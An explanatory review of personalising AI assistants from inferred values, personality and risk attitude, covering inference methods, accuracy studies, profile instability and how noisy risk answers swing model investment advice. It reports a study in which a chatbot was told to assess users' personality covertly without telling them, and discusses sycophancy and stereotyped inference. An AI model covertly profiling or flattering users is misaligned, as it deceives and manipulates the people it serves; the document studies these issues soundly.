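# Personalising AI assistants from inferred values, motives and risk attitudes: how it goes wrong, how profiles can be misused, and how to oversee it

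## What a psychological profile is and why assistants use one

An AI assistant is a chat program built on a large language model, a system that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Personalisation means that the assistant adapts its answers to what it has been told, or has inferred, about a user. Some of this information is simple, such as a name, a home town or a preference for short replies. A psychological profile is a stored or temporary description of the user's values, needs, attitude to risk, personality or emotional tendencies. Users state part of it themselves, for instance on a settings page, and the system infers the rest from what they wrote or did for other purposes.

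Ingrid, an invented user, is 43 and runs a college admissions office on a steady salary. She rents her flat, has £40,000 in savings, and has talked for a year about leaving to work as a freelance translator. She asks an assistant whether she should leave the job and how she should invest the savings. An assistant that knew nothing about her could only list considerations. An old friend who understood money would want to know what she cares about, what is bothering her this month, how she reacts to losses and whether she could afford one. Psychologists and financial advisers have separate terms for these things, and a profile that confuses them will mislead.

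### What goes into a profile

Values are broad goals that a person ranks by importance and carries from one situation to the next. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one deals with) and universalism (care for everybody and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Achievement and power are neighbours because the same acts can often serve both, while seeking novelty conflicts with respecting tradition. The circle can be summarised by two axes, one running from openness to change to conservation and the other from self-enhancement to concern for others. Schwartz reports evidence from samples in 67 nations that the same values conflict even though people rank them very differently.

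Suppose Ingrid types, "I'd take a pay cut if nobody could tell me how to spend my mornings." A system could conclude that she ranks self-direction high. It should be careful about using the circle of values to infer that she also ranks security low, because the circle describes tendencies across many people. Schwartz (2022) notes that individuals pursue competing values through different acts and at different times, so Ingrid may want both free mornings and a safe pension. He also observes that people are rarely aware of their values until a decision brings two of them into conflict, which makes a question about leaving a job unusually revealing.

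A motive is what currently drives a person to act. In *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) distinguish motives from goals by their force. Crossing a room can be a goal, but a lonely person's wish for a friend is a motive because it pushes them to act. They sorted 161 motives, so a short agreed list is unlikely. If Ingrid types "just tell me I'm not mad for thinking about this", a system could conclude that she wants reassurance tonight. It should not record this as a value, because next week she may want figures instead.

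The labels can be ambiguous. In Schwartz's list, "achievement" means success by social standards. *Navigating Motivation* collects definitions of the achievement motive, including the desire to do something better than before. A profile that says "achievement: high" could mean either.

Psychologists use "needs" more strictly. Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, hold that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (roughly, connection with other people). If that is right, "needs autonomy" in a profile doesn't distinguish one person from another, because people differ only in how far their present lives meet the need. Autonomy here means acting with a sense of choice and endorsement, which is different from independence; Ryan and Deci point out that people can depend on a partner autonomously. If Ingrid types "I want to talk it through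 with my sister first", a system could conclude that relatedness matters in this decision, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she lacks autonomy.

With money, the most important distinction is between risk attitude, which is how willing a person is to accept uncertain outcomes, and risk capacity, which is how much loss their circumstances allow them to bear. Ingrid's remark "I looked at my pension in March and felt sick for two days" is evidence about her attitude, while "Rent takes half my pay" is evidence about her capacity and can be interpreted without any psychology.

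CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, published *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* in 2017. The paper further divides attitude to risk into a stable, reasoned, long-term tolerance and short-term reactions to price movements. Only the long-term tolerance should set the level of risk in a portfolio. Ingrid's behaviour over two bad days in March was a short-term reaction, and a system that concluded "low risk tolerance" from it would have mistaken it for her long-term tolerance.

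A thought experiment in the same article shows how capacity differs from tolerance. An investor called Christy puts away $1 million for ten years and will have no need to touch it, so the right level of risk depends on her tolerance alone. If she must instead spend the whole sum on a single purchase on the last day, her tolerance is the same, but her capacity shrinks as the date approaches, and in the final days she should take almost no risk. Ingrid's capacity can also change while her tolerance stays the same. Her steady salary raises it, because future income can cover future spending, and resigning would lower it immediately. Her two questions therefore need to be answered together, and an assistant that knew a lot about her feelings about risk but didn't know her rent would have only half of what it needs to advise her on her savings. The article argues that capacity matters far more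 than tolerance for most investors, and that the industry neglects it because it is harder to measure. MiFID II, the European directive on investment services, requires advisers to ask about a client's ability to bear losses as well as her risk tolerance, under its title *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*.

Personality traits are the most familiar of the constructs. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a teaching text, defines them as characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that persist over time and across situations, whereas a state is how somebody is at the moment. The most widely used system has five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). If Ingrid says "I've kept a spreadsheet of every vacancy since January", a system might conclude that she is conscientious.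 It could not then work out her values from that score, because the links between traits and values are too weak. *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found consistent links between the five traits and Schwartz's values, but most were not large.

### Four ways to make an answer depend on the user

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each by its probability given everything before it, *p*(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁). In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) describe personalisation as adding the user, *U*, as a condition, which gives *p*(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, *U*). The formula doesn't specify where the information about the user goes, and in practice there are four places to put it.

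The operator (the company that runs the assistant) can put **a profile in the prompt**. Its software adds a paragraph before the conversation, such as: "Values independence. Upset by losses. Prefers short answers." This does not change the model itself, and deleting the paragraph removes its effect. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a long history has to be condensed to fit the available space, and that prompts change surface behaviour more readily than the underlying reasoning.

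**Memory of past conversations.** The software keeps notes or old conversations outside the model, searches them when the user asks a new question, and copies what looks relevant into the prompt. The notes can include both what a user provided and what the system inferred, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* explains. Large commercial assistants already work this way. The answer depends partly on what the search finds. When Ingrid asks about her savings in October, the search may find her panic in March but miss her remark about her rent.

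**Fine-tuning on one user's choices.** The operator shows Ingrid pairs of answers, records which she picks, and trains the model further on those picks. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Retraining a whole model for each customer would cost too much, so engineers train a small set of extra parameters for her, called an adapter, and load it when she logs in. Gârbacea cites a system called S-LoRA that serves thousands of adapters at once from one graphics processor.

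**A reward model fitted to the user.** A reward model is a separate model that scores the assistant's answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores *r* such that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B rises with *r*(A) − *r*(B). Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Pooling everyone's comparisons gives one scale for all users. A personalised version adds a user-specific score to the universal one, in the simplest form *r*(A) + *r*ᵤ(A), where *r*ᵤ reflects how this user's choices differ from other people's. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, took early work by Bakker and colleagues as a sign that this was feasible. Bakker's team had trained reward models to predict individual preferences, though they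 did so to find statements a group could agree on.

Gârbacea expects operators to combine the routes, using prompts for the immediate context and training for lasting preferences. Prompts and saved notes are easier to oversee because a reviewer can read them and object to their contents. An adapter contains only numbers, so if it leads the assistant to treat a user as "anxious about money", the reviewer would have to discover that from the assistant's answers.

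### Requests, satisfaction and interests

All four routes need a target, and "what the user wants" is too vague to be one. Kirk and colleagues complained in 2023 that work on alignment (steering models towards human values or preferences) did not clearly distinguish between instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences and values. For an assistant that gives advice, three targets are enough.

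Suppose Ingrid asks an assistant for a letter of resignation. She would be pleased if it also included a line about how brave she is. Her interests, meaning what is good for her or what she would endorse on informed reflection, might call for the letter and a warning to keep six months' rent in cash before she sends it, which she may find irritating. Often what she requests, what pleases her and what is in her interests coincide, as when she asks for a spelling check. They differ when the true answer is unwelcome, which is also when sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery in place of correction, causes harm.

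Serving her interests does not entitle the assistant to overrule her. If it refused, for her own good, to write the letter, it would undermine her autonomy, which Ryan and Deci consider a basic need.

What a user asks for, what satisfies them and what is good for them leave very different amounts of evidence. The operator can see the request, and satisfaction leaves traces such as a thumbs-up or a return visit the next day. Whether the advice was good for Ingrid may show in her bank balance two years later, but nobody reports that to the operator. The operator also has its own reasons to measure satisfaction. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, companies build personalisation mainly because users ask for it, but they also know that it can bring longer sessions and more sales. Kirk and colleagues (2024) do not claim that users would endorse personalised answers on reflection, least of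 all when the system works from inferred signals. Financial advisers settled the principle some time ago. Their job, according to the CFA Institute article, is to steer investors towards better outcomes, not to copy what they already do.

### The case for personalising

An assistant that is the same for everyone still reflects particular people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues looked at who had supplied the human feedback behind early models. In one OpenAI project, five contractors accounted for half of the data, and in one of Anthropic's, about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent. On this view, the default assistant is already personalised to a handful of contractors and to the developers who wrote their guidelines, and the only open question is whether it should also be personalised to the user. The pools have grown, but Gârbacea still contrasts a few thousand annotators with billions of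 users. The effect can be easy to see in a model's answers. When researchers asked WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, what a wedding looks like, it favoured Western and American reference points.

Averaging preferences does not solve this problem. Gârbacea imagines annotators of whom 60 per cent prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with caveats. A model trained on their pooled preferences learns to be direct, which suits the 40 per cent who prefer caveats badly every time. If three such choices each split 60 to 40 independently, a default that follows the majority each time matches only 0.6³ of users, about 22 per cent, on all three. Gârbacea also cites Arrow's 1950 theorem, which proves that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions together. She concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to reward models and draws only the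 modest conclusion, which seems right, that every way of pooling preferences favours someone.

Personalisation also has practical benefits. A personalised assistant can reach a useful answer in fewer prompts, and it can adapt to people the default serves poorly, such as dialect speakers, disabled people and second-language speakers. A tutor can start from what the pupil already knows. Ingrid would not have to explain her rent every time she asked about money. Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark that scores how closely a model reproduces what a particular user wrote or chose. This is a gain in prediction, and a system can predict Ingrid's choices very well without improving them.

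One standard objection to personalisation is that people are happy enough with the default. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never seen the alternative, so their satisfaction proves little. This is a good reply, and it applies equally to satisfied users of a personalised assistant. Another objection is that a million different assistants would have no common standard. She answers with bounds: style and tone may vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and facts and safety information stay the same for everyone. Her answer on manipulation, that a uniform default manipulates people too by homogenising them, is less convincing. Manipulation ordinarily works by concealment or by exploiting a weakness, and a bland default that treats everyone alike does not obviously do either.

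Kirk and colleagues distinguished in 2023 between adapting to a user's preferences in style, to facts about her, and to her values. The case for adapting is strongest for style and facts, but neither requires a *psychological* profile. An assistant can be brief with Ingrid and remember her rent without a theory of her personality. If it needs one at all, it is to advise her on whether freedom is worth the lost salary to her and how much risk she could live with. On these questions, a single default for everyone does most to impose somebody else's values, but a wrong guess about her also does the most harm.

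Personalising an assistant with a psychological profile takes several steps. The operator's system infers a profile from conversation, and somebody should check it before advice depends on it. The operator decides what to store and who may use it. The assistant then tailors its answers, and the system learns from how the user reacts. Each step can fail in its own way, and a mistake at one step carries into the next. It takes measurement to find out how months of such use affect people and whether the same profile makes manipulation more effective. The answers bear on what the law should cover and what a reviewer should test.

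## Inferring values and personality from conversation: methods and accuracy

Users reveal a lot about themselves in ordinary conversations with a chatbot. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and used a language model to classify the 1.24 million messages. The model flagged personal information in 34.5 per cent of them. Only 1.5 per cent of the flagged messages revealed an age and 0.3 per cent a gender, but a quarter mentioned work or study, and 11.6 per cent revealed a mood, a state of mind or something about the writer's personality. Such messages give an operator plenty of material for a psychological profile, but a model may misread much of it.

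### From chat text to a profile

A language model can infer a user's values and personality from cues in what she says and how she says it. Ingrid's remark that she would take a pay cut for free mornings is a cue of content. Whether she uses emojis, writes in full sentences or hedges every request is a cue of style. One cue seldom means much, but the model can combine many weak ones. It has learned from its training text which ways of writing tend to go with which kinds of people, and it has also learned the stereotypes in that text.

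The simplest way to get a judgement from the model is to paste the conversation into a prompt and ask for a rating of each trait from 1 to 5. Alternatively, the prompt can ask the model to answer a personality questionnaire as the user would, item by item. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tried both in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*. They found that having the model first pick out telling phrases and consider what they implied did not make its direct ratings more accurate. They attribute this to personality being spread thinly over everything a person says, so that reasoning in steps helps less than it does with a factual problem.

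A model can also form a judgement about a user without being asked to. As it processes a message, its activations (the numbers it computes to produce the next word) come to encode an estimate of who is writing. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations, can recover the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and that changing the activations changes the model's answers. A reviewer who searched the operator's database for stored profiles would not find these estimates.

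An explicit judgement is either a set of scores ("conscientiousness: 4 out of 5") or a description ("puts independence before salary, but worries about money"). The prompt can also ask for reasons, but the model generates those too, and they can sound convincing even when they don't describe how it reached its judgement.

### Accuracy on personality traits

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) was an early test on live conversation. Its 566 American participants each exchanged 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4, without knowing the study's purpose, and then filled in a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. The chatbot was given one of three instructions. The first was to rate the user's personality in natural conversation and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". The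 second was to get to know the user, as if meeting them for the first time. The third was only "You are a helpful assistant." GPT-4 then scored each transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

The average correlation with the questionnaire was 0.443 for the covert assessor, 0.218 for the new acquaintance and 0.117 for the helpful assistant. A correlation of 1 would mean that the inferred scores rose and fell exactly with the questionnaire scores, and 0 would mean that they did not track them at all. An operator could therefore nearly quadruple the helpful assistant's correlation by changing a few sentences that users never see. It made no significant difference whether participants were told to chat with the bot or to use it as they pleased. They did not find the covert assessor less natural or pleasant than the new acquaintance.

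Later results vary about as widely. Zhu and colleagues gave three newer models transcripts of real interviews with 518 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences, then compared the models' personality ratings with a ten-item questionnaire. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) got higher correlations by having a chatbot ask each participant 20 questions, such as how they had handled a recent mistake, and follow up on vague answers. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, but only 33 people took part.

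If inferred and measured scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the probability that a person's inferred score falls on the correct side of average is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, compared with ½ for a coin toss.

| What the model read | Participants | Correlation with questionnaire | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a covert assessor (Peters and colleagues) | 566 across the three chats | 0.44 on average | 65% |
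| Chat with a new acquaintance | as above | 0.22 on average | 57% |
| Chat with a helpful assistant | as above | 0.12 on average | 54% |
| Interview transcripts (Zhu and colleagues) | 518 | 0.25 at best | 58% |
| Twenty guided chats (Matšenas and colleagues) | 33 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62–70% |

The helpful assistant row, at 54 per cent, most resembles ordinary use, but 15 messages is very little, and real users leave months of history. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) studied such histories in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* They obtained over 62,000 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain and trained a model that predicted traits with up to 60 per cent accuracy, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). That figure is the best result, and it is a small gain over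 guessing if the model chooses between high and low, but a large one if it chooses among three equally common levels.

More text improves accuracy only up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues cut the interviews to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), most correlations fell below 0.06. Correlations were highest at about 1,000 tokens, and the complete interviews produced larger errors.

Running the system again is a poor way to check a profile, because a model can repeat its errors. In the same experiments, GPT-4o mini scored the transcripts three times. Its trait scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 1.00, but they were mostly wrong. An operator could not correct the errors with one standard adjustment either, because the models in the interview study rated far too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious,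 whereas GPT-4 in the 2024 study tended to score people too low on every trait.

All these figures come from models that newer ones have surpassed, and a stronger model may well infer more from the same text. But even a stronger model is limited by what the text contains, and a hundred requests to fix a spreadsheet contain little evidence of how warm somebody is with friends.

### Twenty people look at their own values

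Values might be easier to infer than traits, since people talk about what matters to them. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people, nearly all in their twenties, chatted over several weeks with "Day", a companion chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions described a casual conversation with a good friend and did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each. They also answered a 57-item questionnaire covering the 19 values in a refined version of Schwartz's list. A language model answered the same items on their behalf, using only the chats, and gave a reason for each answer.

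On the six-point scale, the model matched the participant's rating exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 17 and 44 per cent for guessing evenly between the six points. The rank correlation, which compares order and ignores the size of the gaps, was about 0.58. Counting near-misses can overstate a model's accuracy, however. For the value of forming one's own ideas, the model came within one point three times in four, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.01. Presumably the model and most participants rated that value high, but the model could not tell which participants rated it higher. Chance-corrected agreement was much higher for achievement (0.41) and humility (0.48).

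Some of the successes were impressive. One participant had never discussed national security, but the model inferred from his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school that he would rate "my country is secure and stable" a 5, as he had. The failures followed patterns. Another participant hadn't mentioned the subject either, and the model treated his silence as indifference and gave the same item a 2, while he gave it a 5. A third had eaten a cheap kebab, which the model took as evidence that he did not care about wealth. A woman who had described herself as embarrassed to exist got the top score for avoiding public shame, although she said she didn't much care what others thought of her. Across the group, the model rated self-direction too high and tradition too low. If Ingrid went to church every Sunday but never mentioned it, her profile would probably not reflect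 it.

Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that a map of the topics in their chats was accurate, and 17 worried about companies building such profiles. Thirteen finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet in a blind comparison, 15 chose the chart based on their own questionnaire answers over the one the model had inferred.

A user's approval is weak evidence that a profile is correct, especially if the user has read the model's explanation first. The man who was given a 2 on national stability because he hadn't mentioned it read the model's explanation, that this was not something he really thought about, and found himself agreeing. Perhaps he had learned something about himself, but the model's only evidence was that the subject had not come up, and a fluent sentence was enough to make him doubt his own answer. Yun and colleagues treat such reactions as evidence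 of perceived accuracy only. In the study by Matšenas and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's profile equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, although the two agreed only moderately. Yun and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask what the user thinks before it shows its own view.

### Why questionnaires are an imperfect standard

Some of the disagreement came from the questionnaire. After reading the model's reasons, two participants realised that they had misread items. A Korean participant said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale. Another participant hesitated to endorse "secure and stable" because it might make her sound like a Republican. People also describe themselves as they would like to be. Matšenas and colleagues call validation against self-report "inherently circular", because nobody can observe true personality directly.

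Random measurement error in a questionnaire lowers its correlations with other measures. If the questionnaire's reliability (the share of variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people) is *R*, even a perfect measure of the trait can correlate with it at no more than √*R*. The value scales in Yun's study had a median internal consistency of 0.72, one estimate of reliability, which gives a ceiling of 0.85. Correcting for this error raises a correlation of 0.25 to only 0.29. If reliability were as poor as 0.5, the corrected correlation would still be only 0.35. Random error in the questionnaires therefore does not explain why the interview results were so weak.

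### Descriptions in place of scores

Researchers can also test a profile without a questionnaire, by checking whether it predicts what a person will choose next. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, using profiles written in ordinary sentences. They started with ratings that people had already given, such as whether a comment was toxic or which side they took on a political question. One model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values that could explain them. Another model then predicted the person's rating of a new item from that description alone.

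Sorensen and colleagues scored predictions by their average surprisal, −log *p*(answer), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's real answer. The information in a profile is the average surprisal with no knowledge of the person minus the average with the profile. On all four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the information the model gained from the original ratings. They usually predicted answers better than demographic details did, except on an American opinion survey in which party affiliation was very informative.

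The main advantage for an assistant is that people can read the descriptions. Ingrid can dispute "puts security before independence" more easily than "security: 0.62". If someone edits the description, the predictions also change in the corresponding direction. But this doesn't prove that the description states her actual reasons. Someone who always votes for lower taxes may do so out of principle or because they are short of money, and either description would predict the vote. The descriptions were also derived from ratings, and chats contain far fewer clear choices.

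In the same experiments, giving each person one of eight shared descriptions predicted their ratings about as well as writing a separate description for each person, on two of the datasets. An operator might therefore get most of the benefit of individual profiles by working out which of a few broad types a user resembles, which would require knowing less about her.

### What changes from one conversation to the next

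If a system reads Ingrid's messages on the night her pension fell and concludes that she is high in neuroticism, it may be describing her reaction to that event more than her usual personality. Psychologists separate the two with the equation ψ = τ + σ + ε, where ψ is the profile extracted on one occasion, τ is the person's stable tendency (the trait), σ is the effect of her present situation (the state) and ε is measurement error.

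Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, applied the model to 1,667 users of the forum site Reddit. They took three posts by each user from different communities and extracted 26 scores from every post, covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Then they calculated how much of the variation lay between people:

Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + Var(σ) + Var(ε)).

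Differences between users accounted for 26 per cent of the variation with a method based on word lists and 28 per cent with one based on a language model. The rest was variation between posts by the same user.

The paper's title says that "state beats trait", which is a stronger claim than its results support. The 74 per cent includes both state (σ) and error (ε), because the calculation estimates them together. The error also seems large. When both methods scored the same posts for the same trait, their scores had an average correlation of only 0.06, so they barely agreed on, for example, which people were more neurotic. Harry and colleagues reply that the two methods gave each post a similarly shaped profile overall, with an average correlation of 0.71. But two methods could get that result by giving almost everyone the same typical profile, with kindness scored above power.

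They also sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that only 5.3 per cent of users stayed in the same type for all three posts. Assigning posts at random to six equally common types would give 2.8 per cent. Either people really vary that much from post to post, or the method's results are close to random.

Their better argument is that the scores moved in sensible directions. Both methods gave higher neuroticism scores to posts in a depression forum than to posts in a general one, and higher security and achievement scores to posts about personal finance. So some of the within-person variation reflects the situation, or at least the topic.

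For an operator that wants to keep a fixed profile, it matters little how much of the 74 per cent is mood and how much is error, because neither will carry over to the next conversation. Averaging over several posts increases the stable share. If the fluctuations are independent, the stable share of an average over *k* posts is *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the stable share for a single post. With ρ = 0.26, three posts give 51 per cent and ten give 78. Ten late-night conversations about the same pension would not meet the independence condition, because the same worry would affect all of them. A profile drawn from one conversation is best treated as a description of that conversation, and a trait should enter a lasting profile only after it has appeared in several different settings.

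### Small changes of wording, and users whom models misread

Small changes to a message can shift a model's implicit estimates of the user. An informal experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, changed one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages, giving 520 pairs, and used probes to measure how the model's estimates shifted. Adding a single emoji changed the estimated gender in 15 per cent of the relevant messages, always from male to female, and the estimated socioeconomic status in 25 per cent. Words such as "cheapest" or "five-star" changed the estimated status in 27 per cent of pairs. Typing errors lowered the estimated education in 8 per cent, while switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect. Three other open models, the largest with nine billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

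The probe's estimate depends as much on its starting point as on the cue. With a neutral message, the probe put the chance that the user was male at 94 per cent. "As a dad of three" raised it to 99.6 per cent, but "as a mum of three" lowered it only to 50 per cent. Both phrases moved the estimate by the same amount, 2.75, on the log-odds scale, where evidence adds up. The estimate fell only to even odds after a plain statement to the contrary because it had started so far towards "male".

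Such a shift can change the answer. When a user asked how to stay calm in turbulence on a long flight, adding one emoji changed the model's estimate of the user's gender to female, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. Changing the internal estimate back to male while keeping the emoji removed this effect. This is one example, and these probes measured demographics and mood, not values. But a psychological profile is supposed to prevent replies that assume anxiety because of an emoji.

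Larger models also fall back on default guesses. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users stated their demographics and asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to infer age, gender and country from the remaining histories of 1,057 people. It correctly identified 89 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. It also identified 95 per cent of the Indians, 75 per cent of the Nigerians and 53 per cent of the Pakistanis, and mistook many of the others from these countries for Americans or Britons. It placed about a third of users aged 35 to 44, which would be Ingrid's group, in the right age group, and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

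Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and up-to-date interests with young people. These associations would mislead it about, for example, a 50-year-old woman in Lahore who writes software in good English.

It is less clear whether personality inferences fail for the same people. Peters and colleagues compared subgroups and found few differences in accuracy. They rightly consider the comparison preliminary, because all their participants lived in the United States and the sample was so small that they could only compare halves, such as people above and below the age of 36. Large errors for a 70-year-old would not have shown up in the results for the older half.

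## Checking a profile before advice depends on it: the case of risk attitude

An error in a profile does damage only through the advice based on it. Little follows if a system wrongly records that Ingrid is extraverted, but if it wrongly records that she is happy to gamble with her savings, she could end up with thousands of pounds in the wrong place. Before an operator lets advice depend on a profile, it should know how large the error usually is and how much it changes the advice. For most psychological constructs, nobody has measured both. Risk attitude is the exception, because economists and psychologists have often asked the same people the same question about risk twice.

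*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys suggesting that over half of adults in the United States and Britain have used language models for guidance on their own money. A badly chosen share of stocks can be expensive, even when the error is too much caution. According to King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the models tested chose safer portfolios than professional advisers did, and this caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 over 20 years.

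Almost all the evidence on measurement error concerns attitudes that people stated when asked. Attitudes that a system infers from chats have the same problems and some extra ones.

### How steady one answer about risk is

In 2007 and 2009, interviewers for the US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households how much financial risk they were willing to take when they saved or invested. The four possible answers ranged from substantial risks for substantial returns to no risk. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times. In the second interview, 41 per cent chose a different answer, and 7.5 per cent moved by two or more levels. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47.

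The 2008 financial crisis happened between the interviews, so some of these people presumably had good reasons to change their minds. But there was no general shift in one direction, as the average answer rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on the four-point scale. Bakshi and colleagues also used a comparison from a calmer period, in which 171 people in Basel and Berlin rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and again six months later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36 per cent of people changed their rating by two points or more.

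These figures are typical of the field. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Self-reported willingness to take risks had an average reliability of 0.61, and measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than those with one. Behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, had a reliability of only 0.25. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.8 as the level that counts as evidence of a reliable measure. That threshold usually applies to retests one or two weeks apart, so it is a little strict for retests two years apart, but 0.47 is still far below it.

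A person's attitude to risk can also differ between areas of life. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of someone who leaves little time to catch a flight but is very careful with a pension, and cites correlations of about 0.5 between domains. Ingrid's willingness to leave a steady job is therefore only weak evidence about how she would want to invest £40,000. Different ways of measuring risk aversion can also rank the same people differently, so the choice of measure partly determines who counts as cautious.

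### The same client with a different answer

Bakshi and colleagues tested how this unsteadiness affects advice. They drew 800 households from the American panel and gave seven models from five providers each household's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and the person's answer to the risk question. The models had to recommend what percentage of the financial assets to hold in stocks. The researchers then sent the same description with the person's 2007 answer replaced by their 2009 answer. The test needs no view about the right portfolio because it measures only how much the recommendation depends on that one answer.

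The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, including households whose answer stayed the same. Among households whose answer changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Sending the same prompt twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of this. Three rewordings of the prompt, including one with an instruction to act in the client's best interest, also made little difference.

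For GPT-6.1 Sol, a typical case, each step between neighbouring answers moved the recommendation by 26.7 points. On Ingrid's savings, ticking one box instead of the next would shift about £10,700. In another test, when a client's rating was 0 out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for all 100 households they advised, whatever their age or wealth.

Younger clients received the least steady advice. Their recommended stock share moved by an average of 20 points for people under 40, compared with 10 for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often, and the models capped the stock share of older clients, which left less room for it to move. Poorer households also had larger swings than richer ones, but that gap mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, income and education.

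The audit does not show that models are worse than human advisers. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, in *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, found that advisers' recommendations depend partly on their own characteristics and portfolios. However, human advice may react less to the client's declared risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues cite a later study by the same group in which a model responded to it about three times as strongly as people did.

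### How far the advice should move

If Ingrid has really become more cautious, her profile should change, and so should the advice she gets. Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of measurement error, shows how to work out how much weight to give a new answer.

Let *x* be the client's answer, *t* her true attitude and *e* the noise, so that *x* = *t* + *e*. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in answers that reflects true attitude, var(*t*)/var(*x*), and the retest correlation of 0.47 estimates it. Let *m* be the answer predicted from the facts in the profile, and *R*² the share of the variation in answers that *m* accounts for, which was 0.21 in the American panel.

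A client's answer will usually differ from what her facts predict, and the difference is *x* − *m* = (*t* − *m*) + *e*. Part of it is a real departure from people like her and part is noise. The best linear estimate of her attitude keeps only the real share:

λ = var(*t* − *m*) / var(*x* − *m*).

Because *m* is the best linear prediction, what it leaves over is uncorrelated with it, and the variances can simply be subtracted: var(*t* − *m*) = var(*t*) − var(*m*), and likewise for *x*. Dividing the top and bottom by var(*x*) gives

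λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

The estimate of Ingrid's attitude is then *m* + λ(*x* − *m*). The answers are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). If her age, income and savings predict a 2, an answer of 1 gives an estimate of 1.67, and an answer of 3 gives 2.33. A change of one level in the answer moves the estimate by only a third of a level, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 26.7 points should shrink to about 9. On £40,000, that means moving roughly £3,500 instead of the model's £10,700.

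This calculation treats 26.7 points as the model's response to a client's *true* attitude. If the model had already allowed for noise, the formula would discount the answer twice. To check, Bakshi and colleagues added a line telling the models that answers to this question were very reliable. This hardly changed the responses of five of the seven models, as if they had already been treating the answer as reliable. Claude Haiku 5.5's ordinary response was 89 per cent of its response with the added line, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77 per cent. In theory, both figures should have been 33 per cent. Measured against the responses with the added line, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have.

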